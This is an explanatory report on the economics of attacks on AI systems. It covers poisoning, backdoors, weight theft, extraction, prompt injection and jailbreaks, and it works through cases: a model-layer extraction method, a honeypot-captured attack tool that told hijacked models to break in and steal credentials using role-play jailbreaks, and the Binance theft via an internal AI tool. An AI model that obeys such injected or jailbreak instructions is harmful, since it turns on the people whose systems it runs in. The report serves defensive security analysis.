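# When attackers will move from cheap exploits to sophisticated attacks on AI systems

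## What makes an attack on an AI system cheap or sophisticated?

An AI system is software in which a trained model does part of the work, together with the computers and accounts that run it. Chatbots, coding assistants and spam filters are all AI systems. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of an attack from general computer security, which is any attempt to damage, steal or expose an asset or to use it without permission. This definition covers both guessing an administrator's password and spending a year corrupting the data that a model will learn from.

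A cheap attack on an AI system needs little skill, money or preparation, while a sophisticated one takes a lot of skill, time, money or access to prepare. Most known attacks on AI systems are cheap, although researchers have been demonstrating sophisticated ones for about twenty years. Whether and when attackers will adopt sophisticated attacks depends on what each attack requires and what they gain from it.

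### The parts of an AI system and the attacks on them

An attacker can target other parts of an AI system as well as the model. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) stresses that other software prepares a model's input and acts on its output, and that some inputs never reach a model. The four parts of the system that matter most are the training data, the weights, the servers and accounts around them, and the prompts and documents the model reads.

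Developers train large models on text from many public sources, and an attacker who can write to one of those sources can change what the model learns. This is called data poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes how an attacker can exploit the fact that publishers often distribute training sets as lists of web addresses. The attacker buys some of the domains behind those addresses and replaces the pages. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a 2017 demonstration in which a yellow square on a stop sign made an image model classify the sign as a speed limit sign. A developer can also pick up a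 backdoor by building on a model that an attacker has published, and some backdoors survive further training.

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up a model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the owner's permission and retrain it to stop refusing requests. An attacker can steal the weights directly by getting into the system and copying the file. In model extraction, the attacker instead sends the model many queries and uses the answers to work out facts about its design or weights. Distillation also relies on queries, but the attacker uses the answers to train another model with some of the same abilities. Sources disagree about whether distillation is an attack. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, lists it among 38 ways to steal a model's weights, while *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025)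 treats it as ordinary engineering that many providers forbid in their terms of service. Developers routinely distil their own models, so whether it counts as an attack depends on whether the owner has agreed. Attackers don't need to steal the weights of an open-weight model, because its developer publishes them for anyone to download.

Weights and data sit on servers that people reach through accounts, so the usual ways of breaking into a company also work on an AI company. An attacker may use a leaked password, trick an employee into giving one up (phishing), or find a server left open to the internet. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the victim will install. In late 2022, for example, somebody uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software under the name of a real component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. The standard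 installer preferred the public copy, which collected user names and system files. Smith and Ingram think ordinary intrusions are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, if the attacker can get in.

The remaining attacks work through the model's input. A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, an email or a document. In prompt injection, the model follows these hidden instructions as though its user had given them, and the victim is often the user. In a jailbreak, a user attacks the model with an input that gets it to do what its safeguards should prevent, for instance by framing the request as role-play or writing it in a cipher. An adaptive jailbreak is one that an attacker develops by repeated testing against one particular defence. Classifiers, such as malware detectors, face a related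 threat from adversarial examples, which are inputs that look normal but contain small changes that make the model misjudge them.

People use the names of these attacks loosely. Kiribuchi and colleagues also call jailbreaks "prompt injection", because that term describes the mechanism, while "jailbreak" describes the result. People also call a document "poisoned" when it contains injected instructions, although Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this attack happens while the model is in use, not during training. The difference matters because poisoning training data is slower. The attacker has to wait for a developer to collect the data and train on it, while an injected instruction can work as soon as a model opens the page.

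Much of an attack's cost comes from getting the access it requires. Vassilev and colleagues match each attack to what the attacker must control: some of the training data for poisoning, a document the model will read for prompt injection, the ability to send queries for jailbreaks and extraction, and the model's parameters for direct tampering. Anyone can query a public chatbot for free or for the price of a subscription. To control a closed model's parameters, an attacker may have to steal them first, unless the developer sells a service for customising the model.

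### Cleverness, preparation and repetition

Companies and newspapers tend to call successful attacks sophisticated. The Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* compares two cases from 2015. The Equation group, very probably a division of the US National Security Agency, had built malicious code for the internal software of hard drives from twelve leading manufacturers, where it would survive a complete wipe of the disk. TalkTalk, a British telecommunications company, also described a breach of its systems as "sophisticated and coordinated". Police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old, and the intruders in at least one of the company's breaches that year reportedly used SQL injection, an old technique that inserts database commands into a website's input and that basic precautions block.

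Victims have reasons to exaggerate how sophisticated an attack was. When a firm must tell its customers about a breach, both the firm and its insurance claim look better if no reasonable defence could have stopped the intruders. Press descriptions are therefore poor evidence of the skill and resources an attack required.

It helps to consider separately how ingenious an attack is, how much time and money it takes to prepare, and how much it takes to repeat, because an attack can rank high on one measure and low on another. Getting a spy hired by an AI company takes no technical ingenuity, but it takes months, and the attacker must start again at the next company. A cable that gives an outsider full remote control of a computer is ingenious, but RAND found one on sale for $180. In a 2022 exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company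 Sophos, wrote that the expensive part of using adversarial examples is engineering a tool that can produce varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark, rather than the mathematical optimisation.

Preparation is a fixed cost that the attacker pays once, before the first victim. As an illustration, RAND uses a price of $500,000 to buy or develop a way of running code on someone's computer through the Chrome browser. Spread over fifty targets, that comes to $10,000 each. An intelligence agency that already owns the tool pays only to use it again, so the cost of developing an attack can badly overstate the cost of the agency's next operation.

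A technique can also be hard to invent but cheap to copy. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), a paper by fourteen researchers, describes the first attack to extract precise, nontrivial information from commercial language models through their ordinary query service. The attack exploits the model's last layer, which multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a fixed matrix to produce a score for every word or word-piece in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have tens of thousands of entries, but the lists of scores can vary in only *h* independent directions. Someone who reconstructs more than *h* of these lists can use linear algebra to find *h* and recover the matrix, up to certain symmetries. The researchers found *h* to be 1,024 for OpenAI's ada and 2,048 for babbage, and extracted the whole matrix for less than $20. For the larger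 gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated that the queries would cost under $2,000.

The attack required original research before it was published, but afterwards it required only competent programming and a small amount of money. It recovers one layer of the model rather than a working copy, so a low price does not by itself make it worth running. The attack can also become more expensive again, since a provider can restrict the query settings and detailed probabilities that such attacks rely on.

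Whether an attack is sophisticated or cheap depends on what it takes to prepare at the time someone carries it out, regardless of what it took to invent or takes to repeat. A jailbreak that took a specialist weeks to find is sophisticated when the specialist uses it, but cheap when other people paste it from a forum the next day.

### Who attacks, and what they can spend

Whether an attack is expensive depends on the attacker's budget. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale of attackers, from a lone amateur to a top-priority state operation. The table shows the budgets on that scale alongside what each kind of attacker typically wants.

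| Attacker | What they want | What they can put into one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | Quick money, free use of a model, amusement | One person for days or weeks; up to $1,000 for an amateur, $10,000 for a professional |
| Organised criminals | Income from ransom, fraud or stolen data | About ten professionals for several months; up to $1 million |
| Commercial rivals | A competitor's model or methods without the cost of developing them | Similar to organised criminals, where they use industrial spies |
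| Insiders | Money, revenge, or a cause | Much less money and expertise, but access that outsiders lack |
| States | Intelligence, military or economic advantage | About 100 people for a year and up to $10 million; for the highest priorities, 1,000 people for years and up to $1 billion |

The scale puts criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders on one level because robust defence against each takes a comparable investment, but they otherwise have little in common. A large company could easily spend more than $1 million on stealing from a competitor, and the risk of getting caught probably deters it more than the cost. A senior researcher with a grudge has almost no budget but may already have the access that an outside group would need months to gain.

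Attackers also differ in how they choose victims. A mass attacker uses the same tool on many targets and cares about the average return, so they have little reason to spend extra time on a difficult one. Most opportunists and many criminal groups work this way. A targeted attacker wants a particular victim or asset and will adapt to reach it. States and commercial rivals are usually targeted attackers when they want a specific model.

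Attackers with large budgets seldom spend all they could. The Belfer Center paper calls this the conservation of sophistication, meaning that attackers have an incentive to use the least sophisticated tool that will do the job. Public tools save money and make it harder to tell who was responsible. Deploying a rare tool also risks exposing it, and researchers believe that the Equation group used its hard-drive code just five times. Capable attackers therefore look for the easiest route into a system, just as amateurs do. Such routes are plentiful. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated attacks that use exposed passwords, misconfigured systems or tricked employees as feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. These ratings are the judgements of about twenty specialists, not a count of incidents, but they fit the idea that an attacker rarely needs to do anything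 harder.

### The puzzle, and what would count as a shift

Researchers have studied elaborate attacks far more than attackers have used them. Apruzzese and colleagues refer to thousands of papers that successfully attack machine-learning models. They read all 88 papers on such attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and 80% of these ran their experiments on standard research benchmarks. The few accounts of real failures mostly described attackers who guessed until something worked. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022 about 30% of cyberattacks would use data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. But in 2026 Pustozerova and colleagues wrote that attackers still overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise, and that nobody has yet made large-scale use of attacks optimised against a target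 model. They based this on studies from 2023 and 2024, so their conclusions may be out of date.

Few elaborate attacks may be publicly known because cheap ones still work, so attackers gain too little from elaborate ones to justify the extra expense. Elaborate attacks may also happen without becoming public. RAND reports that many national security experts said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and that most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. The small number of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence about criminals who demand a ransom, since their victims know they were attacked, but much weaker evidence about states.

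The shift to sophisticated attacks is a lasting rise in the number of such attacks that a given class of attacker carries out. The definition is specific to a class because different classes may shift at very different times. Some states may have done so already, while opportunists may never do so. The rise must last because a single spectacular theft would show only that one attacker found one target worth the trouble. Two years of sustained increase is a reasonable, though somewhat arbitrary, test. Sophisticated attacks should also make up a growing share of the class's attacks, since otherwise the rise might simply reflect more attacks of every kind on more AI systems.

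Existing records would need some cleaning before anyone could run this test. Only malicious cases should count, and *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) finds that academics staged some of the supposedly real-world attacks in MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue, without malice. The test should also count incidents rather than reports. The AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports in March 2026 but only 1,366 distinct incidents, according to Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Many of those incidents are accidents or wrongful arrests rather than attacks, and contributors only occasionally fill in the optional field for an attacker's intent.

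A usable record would also note what each attack cost to prepare at the time. Otherwise, attackers using a once-expensive technique that has become cheap would seem willing to spend more. The harm to the defender may be the same either way, but only a rise in what attackers spend counts as a shift to sophisticated attacks.

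## What are attackers doing to AI systems now?

In the best-known cases of 2026, attackers reached AI systems through borrowed or stolen access, servers left open to the internet, and ordinary malware. The public evidence from these cases doesn't show anyone using an attack optimised against a model. One of the operations, the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, still took five months, so attackers can put a lot of effort into an operation while using only familiar techniques.

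### The evidence up to 2023

The claim that attackers don't use elaborate methods comes largely from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which Apruzzese and colleagues presented in February 2023. A gradient shows how a small change in each part of the input would affect a model's output, and researchers use it to find the most damaging change. Several of the paper's authors worked at companies that run large detection systems, so they could describe attacks that outsiders rarely see.

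One of the paper's three case studies describes how Facebook blocks spam. Researchers usually attack the content classifier, but it is only the last of four layers. The earlier layers check whether a script is posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves like a normal user's account. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer caught them, and the same post may get a different response the next time. This makes it harder to use the standard academic method of sending many slightly different inputs and learning from each response. The case study explains why spammers might ignore the classifier, but it doesn't count what they do instead.

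The researchers came closer to a count with phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to collect passwords. They used the July 2022 logs of a commercial detector that judges pages by their appearance. The detector was unsure about 9,174 imitations of the 40 most heavily targeted sites. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that could conceivably be adversarial examples, then worked out what had confused the detector. The phishers had changed how the company's name looked on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped it on 20, and left out the name on 16. Phishers have used tricks like these, which don't require computing a gradient, against text-recognition software for decades.

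However, the detector sent analysts only the pages it was unsure about, so this sample would miss a highly successful adversarial example, which would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that they can't prove how anyone made a page, since an educated guess can look just like a calculated change. Their sample is good evidence that crude methods are common and often work, but weaker evidence that refined methods are absent.

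The remaining case study is a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The rules rewarded using fewer queries, so the team with 320 won. Its two members relied on extensive knowledge of web code and finished on day 42, though they deliberately waited to see how others did and so worked less than that date suggests. The lone contestant in third place finished on day 12. The team with 9,982 queries had automated its attempts, probably with little human effort. A criminal facing a detector with no query limit would probably prefer the automated approach, although it is the least efficient by the usual academic measure, the number of queries.

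Apruzzese and his co-authors also searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when it held over 1,600 reports. The keyword "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" produced six. In his slides for the paper, Apruzzese states that they found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. But attackers have corrupted a model's learning without using any algorithm. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* describes how Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to write racist tweets.

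Attackers might avoid elaborate methods because they can't get the access those methods require. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people working with AI in industry between April and July 2023. They asked what third parties could access and compared the answers with the access that academic attacks assume.

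| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Practitioners reporting that third parties had it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor planted through training data | Training data and the finished system's input | 4.7% |
| Adversarial examples, with a copy of the model | The model and its input | 4.1% |
| Adversarial examples, without a copy | The input only | 34.6% |
| Model stealing through queries | Input and output | 35.3% |

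Lack of access could help explain why poisoning is rare, but it explains much less about adversarial examples, since about a third of the systems were open to them. Query limits make some difference, because the attacks in papers on adversarial examples often needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of practitioners reported. But 15.6% set no limit, so an attacker could have sent their systems as many queries as the attack needed.

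The figure for poisoning also understates the exposure, because it leaves out tampering with public sources and backdoors in other people's models. Nearly half of the practitioners (48.1%) said they further trained models from third parties. The survey measures attackers' opportunities, so it can't show how many attackers tried. It also left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about companies that rent a language model and connect it to their own files.

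Later research has described more new attacks than observations of real attackers. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines Gmail, which uses a model called Magika to identify a file's type and send it to a suitable malware detector. The researchers altered malicious files so that Gmail sent them to the wrong detector, which improved their chance of getting through. Magika is public, so attackers have the access that most companies withhold. However, the researchers acknowledge that a real attacker might make random changes and keep whichever worked, instead of using gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software for detecting network intrusions, still cites the 2022 paper to say there is no concrete evidence that real intruders use gradients.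 Because that finding is from 2022, a judgement about 2026 has to rest mainly on recent incidents.

### Unauthorised use of models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. It gave access to about 40 companies. A handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement. According to Bloomberg's account, relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member was a third-party contractor for Anthropic. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location, based on information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

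The group reportedly used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

Nobody has published the cost, but the group seems to have spent very little to use a model it couldn't have bought. It relied, though, on a contractor's access and the proceeds of someone else's break-in, neither of which a random outsider would have. The reports don't suggest that the group copied the model's weights, so Anthropic could presumably shut it out by closing the route it used. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, concluded that if a Discord group could get in, China already had, but that is speculation. His observation that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access is more useful, because an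 attacker needs only one of them.

Other attackers want computing power and don't much care whose model supplies it. They find an unprotected model or steal the key to a paid account, and the owner pays for the use. Security companies call this LLMjacking. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, describes a case that the security company Symantec caught with a honeypot, a decoy server made to look like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, the operators of an attack tool sent the decoy their complete instructions, expecting a working model to carry them out.

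The instructions told the model to scan the internet for targets, break in through common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The request defined about 74 tools for the model, including controls for a network of hijacked computers. Running this on a stranger's model would let the operators avoid paying for it, stay anonymous and escape providers' account bans for abuse.

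The request also contained a jailbreak. One part described reading passwords and configuration files as ordinary development work, and another cast the model as a fictional companion for whom any refusal would be a betrayal. These look more like generic tricks than an adaptive jailbreak, although we can't tell from the text alone how much testing went into it.

Getting in was easy, since it required only an open server or a stolen key. Building the tool took more work, the kind of engineering that Berlin, the head of AI at Sophos, called the expensive part of an attack. That up-front work makes sense for a mass attacker, because most AI services accept requests in the same format and one scanner can find them all. It is not known whether the tool made money. The decoy never carried out the instructions, so Symantec learned what the operators wanted but not what they earned elsewhere.

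Most requests to the decoy were simpler attempts to look for models, try stolen keys or probe for exposed configuration files. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses during the monitoring period, but one attacker can send thousands of requests from changing addresses, so we can't tell from these counts how many attackers there were.

### The Binance theft

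On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies it. The public account comes mainly from Binance's own incident report, summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The operation began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team wanted to install an AI coding tool. He clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program developers use to install other software, according to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026). Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed his credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

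In September they contacted another engineer, who was looking for a job. Posing as an invented company, they interviewed him several times and sent him a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers, and within four minutes they drained 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets.

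The headline about "vibe coding" (having an AI write software from loose instructions) overstates the importance of the June download. Binance caught that infection, and the attackers benefited mainly by learning whom to approach next. The malicious package exploited an engineer's interest in AI without attacking a model, much as the fake PyTorch component did in 2022. Much of the industry is exposed to this kind of attack, since 88.8% of the practitioners Grosse and colleagues surveyed used open-source code to develop their models.

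In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, describes the internal AI tool as the only new element of the attack. He calls the rest classic: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad permission. Even the AI step may have been straightforward, because the attackers already controlled an employee's computer and could probably use the tool as that employee would. They may not have needed prompt injection, which is most useful to someone who can't give a model instructions directly. The operators of the agent that Symantec caught didn't need it either, because they could send instructions straight to any model they found.

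The theft was still a sophisticated attack, because the attackers spent five months preparing it and invented a company. Binance called the deception of its engineer "more advanced and deceptive than previously seen social engineering approaches", though victims have reasons to describe attacks that way. About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, leaving roughly $3.45 billion. The attackers' costs are unknown, but even a budget of $10 million, the most that the scale in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allows for an ordinary state operation, would be about 0.3% of the remaining amount.

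The theft shows that some attackers will already prepare at length when the prize is big enough. These attackers put that effort into deceiving staff and used the AI tool as a step towards the money, so the theft is little evidence of whether anyone is ready to mount an elaborate attack on a model.

### What incident records miss

Incident records can miss attacks that nobody notices. The Discord group was still using Mythos Preview when reporters described its access, and a quieter group might have kept that access longer. Companies are poorly placed to judge how often attacks go unnoticed. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how detectable attacks were, but discarded the question because the answers scattered so widely around the middle of a 100-point scale.

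Other attacks stay hidden because someone has a reason not to report them. Segal points out that an employee who suspects a job interview was fake can't report it without revealing that they were looking for another job. He has no information that this happened at Binance, but he suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward. A theft of $6.3 billion becomes public anyway, but a failed attempt, or one that got only a list of colleagues, may not.

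The companies that publish most of the evidence also choose what to look for and what to call it. Symantec's decoy imitated an unprotected server, so it attracted people who look for unprotected servers and could not have recorded somebody poisoning a training set. Segal's company makes a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, so he has a commercial interest in fake interviews. Their observations may still be accurate, but the published cases don't reliably show how common each kind of attack is.

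Some unrecorded attacks are surely elaborate, particularly those by states, which have the most reason to stay hidden. But huge numbers of simple attacks go unrecorded too. Few of the 127,000 requests to Symantec's decoy would have led to an incident report if they had reached an ordinary company's server, and few blurred logos on phishing pages lead to one. Better records might therefore raise the count of elaborate attacks without raising their share of the total.

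Opportunists and mass attackers almost certainly rely mainly on simple exploits. They make many attempts, many of their victims eventually notice a bill or a loss, and the evidence from 2022 and 2026 agrees despite coming from quite different systems. The best-funded thieves already prepare for months, but in the one large case they spent that time targeting people and ordinary computers. Public incidents still reveal very little about states that want a model for their own use.

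## When does a costly attack pay?

For an attacker who wants money, a sophisticated attack is worth using only if it earns more than it costs and is more profitable than anything else the attacker could do, including using a cheap attack. A profitable attack can therefore go unused for years because something easier pays better.

### The break-even formula

An attacker who goes after one target succeeds with probability *p* and gains *G* from a success, so the expected gain is *pG*. The attempt costs *c* whether or not it works. Multiplying the difference by the number of targets, *N*, and subtracting the fixed cost of preparation, *F*, gives the profit from the whole campaign:

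Profit = *N*(*pG* − *c*) − *F*

An attacker's gain can be much smaller than the victim's loss. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that turning access into money is much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen bank passwords has to recruit "money mules", people who receive a transfer and send the money on in a way that can't be reversed. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the thief runs out of mules long before running out of passwords. Herley also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million.

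Setting the profit to zero gives the break-even number of targets, *F* ÷ (*pG* − *c*). If preparation costs $350,000 and the attacker expects to net $150 per target, they need 2,334 targets to make a profit. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula to explain why criminals concentrate on popular software. An exploit (a working way to abuse a flaw) costs less to develop for a program with 10,000 users than for one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attacks on the smaller program rarely recover the development cost.

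One very large prize can justify the cost of an attack as well as thousands of small ones can. The thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 ended up with roughly $3.45 billion. For a prize of that size, a $10 million operation would break even with a success chance of about 0.3%. Almost any amount of preparation makes sense for that much money, so the theft is a poor guide to what attackers will do for ordinary prizes.

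### Why a profitable attack can go unused

Suppose a criminal group can attack companies' AI systems in two ways. The figures are invented.

| | Targets (*N*) | Success rate (*p*) | Gain per success (*G*) | Cost per target (*c*) | Fixed cost (*F*) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap attack | 10,000 | 2% | $2,000 | $20 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Costly attack | 2,000 | 10% | $2,000 | $50 | $350,000 | −$50,000 |

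Before the fixed cost of preparation, the costly attack earns an expected $150 per target, compared with $20 for the cheap one. But it reaches only 2,000 targets, and the $300,000 they bring in doesn't cover the preparation, so the group uses the cheap attack.

Suppose defenders halve the success rate of the cheap attack, or automation cuts the fixed cost of the costly one to $150,000, or both.

| What changes | Cheap attack earns | Costly attack earns | The group's best choice |
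|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200,000 | −$50,000 | Cheap attack |
| Better defence | $0 | −$50,000 | Give up |
| Automation | $200,000 | $150,000 | Cheap attack |
| Both | $0 | $150,000 | Costly attack |

With better defence alone, the cheap attack earns nothing and the group goes out of business. With automation alone, the costly attack becomes profitable, but the group ignores it because the cheap one earns $50,000 more. The group switches to the costly attack only when both changes happen together, so showing that a sophisticated attack would make money is not enough to predict that anyone will use it.

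The shift requires both conditions to hold, but one event can be enough to cause it. Automation alone could do so by cutting the fixed cost below $100,000, because the costly attack would then earn more than $200,000. Once the fixed cost is down to $150,000, the cheap attack's success rate only has to fall from 2% to just under 1.75%. After a long period of falling costs, a fairly small improvement in basic security could therefore be enough to make the group switch.

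Competition can make the cheap attack unprofitable, just as defence can. If a second group hits the same 10,000 targets and the two split the proceeds, each group's expected return falls from $40 per target to $20, which only just covers the cost.

The example leaves out two practical obstacles. The group has to raise $350,000 before it earns anything, and if it can't, it can't use the attack, however profitable it would be. It also has to guess the success rate before building anything. Both obstacles make the group more likely to stay with the attack it already knows.

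Recent theoretical work treats giving up as a normal response to good defence. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a race in which the attacker searches for a flaw while the defender tries to find and repair it first. The attacker's optimal effort falls to zero once the defender's rate of finding flaws, multiplied by the rate of repairing them, reaches a threshold. The threshold is the value of a successful attack times the productivity of the attacker's search, divided by the cost of searching. At a quarter of the threshold, an attacker who chooses the optimal effort still has a 50% chance of success.

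However, an attacker in this model may at first respond to better defence by working harder to stay competitive, and quit only later. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, finds a similar rise and fall in a model where both sides invest in AI. An attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and also undermines the defender's AI, but the second benefit exists only once the defender has some AI. In Bono's account, when adopting AI had a high fixed cost, attackers therefore waited until defenders had invested enough to make it worthwhile. He puts that fixed cost at about zero today.

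That figure is an assumption, and it covers the cost of starting to use AI tools, which is much lower than the cost of preparing something like a poisoned training set. But if attackers often try harder before they quit, expensive attacks could increase briefly just before they decline, so it makes sense to count only a sustained increase as a shift.

### Punishment and exposure

A criminal also has to allow for getting caught. If the chance of punishment during a campaign is *q*, and the attacker would pay an amount *S* to avoid that punishment, the expected penalty is *qS*:

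Profit = *N*(*pG* − *c*) − *F* − *qS*

A penalty that is equally likely for both attacks doesn't change which is better, but it makes both less attractive compared with giving up. In the last row of the table, the $150,000 profit disappears if the group faces a 15% chance of a punishment it would pay $1 million to avoid. If police put more effort into investigating elaborate attacks, the penalty also pushes the group back towards cheap ones.

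In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith (2003) add the risk that using an attack will reveal it. They build on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which an offender weighs the benefit of a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. Their thief has found an unreported flaw in software that many organisations use. Each theft brings expected loot, but also an expected fine and a chance that defenders discover the method and patch the flaw.

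A thief who robs one victim after another can keep going until that happens. If each use has a 5% chance of exposing the exploit, the thief can expect to use it 20 times on average. The value of the exploit is therefore:

Value = (expected loot − expected fine) ÷ chance of exposure

If a thief keeps $20,000 per theft after the expected fine, the exploit is worth $400,000 when each theft has a 5% chance of exposing it, and $200,000 when the chance is 10%. A thief who had to pay $350,000 to develop it would go ahead only in the first case. Defenders who get better at noticing how thieves break in can thus make an expensive attack unprofitable, even without arresting anyone or blocking the first theft.

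Other thieves automate the attack and hit many victims at once, before anyone can write a patch. Schechter and Smith assume that the thief can lose all the loot if any one victim detects the attack, so each extra target adds money but also raises the risk of losing everything. If all targets hold the same amount and each adds one percentage point to the chance of losing everything, the thief does best with about 50 targets. If each adds two points, the best number is about 25, and the expected take falls by half. An automated program also can't tailor the theft to each victim, and many break-ins at once are harder to hide.

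How much the fear of punishment deters attackers is debatable. Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, assume that internet attackers run a negligible risk of arrest and are limited mainly by cost. That assumption is probably closer to the truth for a group attacking from a country that won't extradite its members. Exposure still matters to such a group, because a patch can ruin its investment.

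### Why most weaknesses go unused

Florêncio and Herley asked why most people come to no harm even though they ignore security advice. People reuse passwords, base them on their pets' names and skip updates, but estimates suggest that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year. If attackers always exploited the weakest link in each person's defences, the figure should have been far higher.

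Their explanation is that a mass attacker has to make a profit on average across everyone they attack. Suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, that a program could find the dog's name online for 1% of people, and that it could find the bank username for 1%. The attack then works on about one person in a million. If each account holds $100, the expected gain is a hundredth of a cent per person attacked. If 100 attackers try this, they all get into the same few accounts and have to split that gain.

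Someone who uses their dog's name as a password is safe from mass attacks because too few people do the same to make looking up dogs' names worthwhile. They lose this protection when an attacker wants their account in particular. That attacker can look up the one name, and only needs the method with the best chance of success for its cost against that victim.

An attacker may also pass up one attack because another is easier. Florêncio and Herley compare a bank account behind an ordinary password with one that also requires a one-time code. A thief can get past the code by intercepting a live session, but has to be ready when the customer logs in, has only that session to take the money, and can't sell the access afterwards. Thieves have little reason to do this while equally valuable accounts have only passwords.

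An attacker who must give each victim individual attention also has to find the right victims. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) gives the example of an attacker who needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, in a population where one person in 10,000 is worth attacking. That attacker needs a visible feature that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else, and few features are that informative. The paper concludes that a targeted attacker needs victims whose value is both visible and concentrated among a few people.

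Most companies that use AI are hard to tell apart in this way, which gives them some protection. The leading AI developers lack this protection because they are well known and the value of their models is highly visible and concentrated.

### The work-averse attacker

The break-even formula describes a single choice, but attackers who already have a working method must also decide when to replace it. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that mass attackers put off developing a new exploit for as long as the old one brings in enough money. The old exploit loses value as people patch their machines:

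*N*(*t*) = *Nθe*^(−*λt*)

Here *N* is the total number of machines, *θ* the share that had the flaw at the start, *λ* the rate at which their owners patch it, and *t* the time since the attack began. If 200,000 machines out of a million start with the flaw and owners patch 90% of the remaining unpatched ones every six months, the attacker can still reach 20,000 machines after six months and 2,000 after a year.

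The income shrinks, but keeping the old exploit running costs almost nothing, while a new one requires a large payment up front. When the new exploit is too expensive to be worth adopting at once, the best time to introduce it is:

*T*\* = (1/*δ*) ln[*C*/*r* − (*δ*/(*λ* + *δ*))(*θ*′ − *θ*)*N*]

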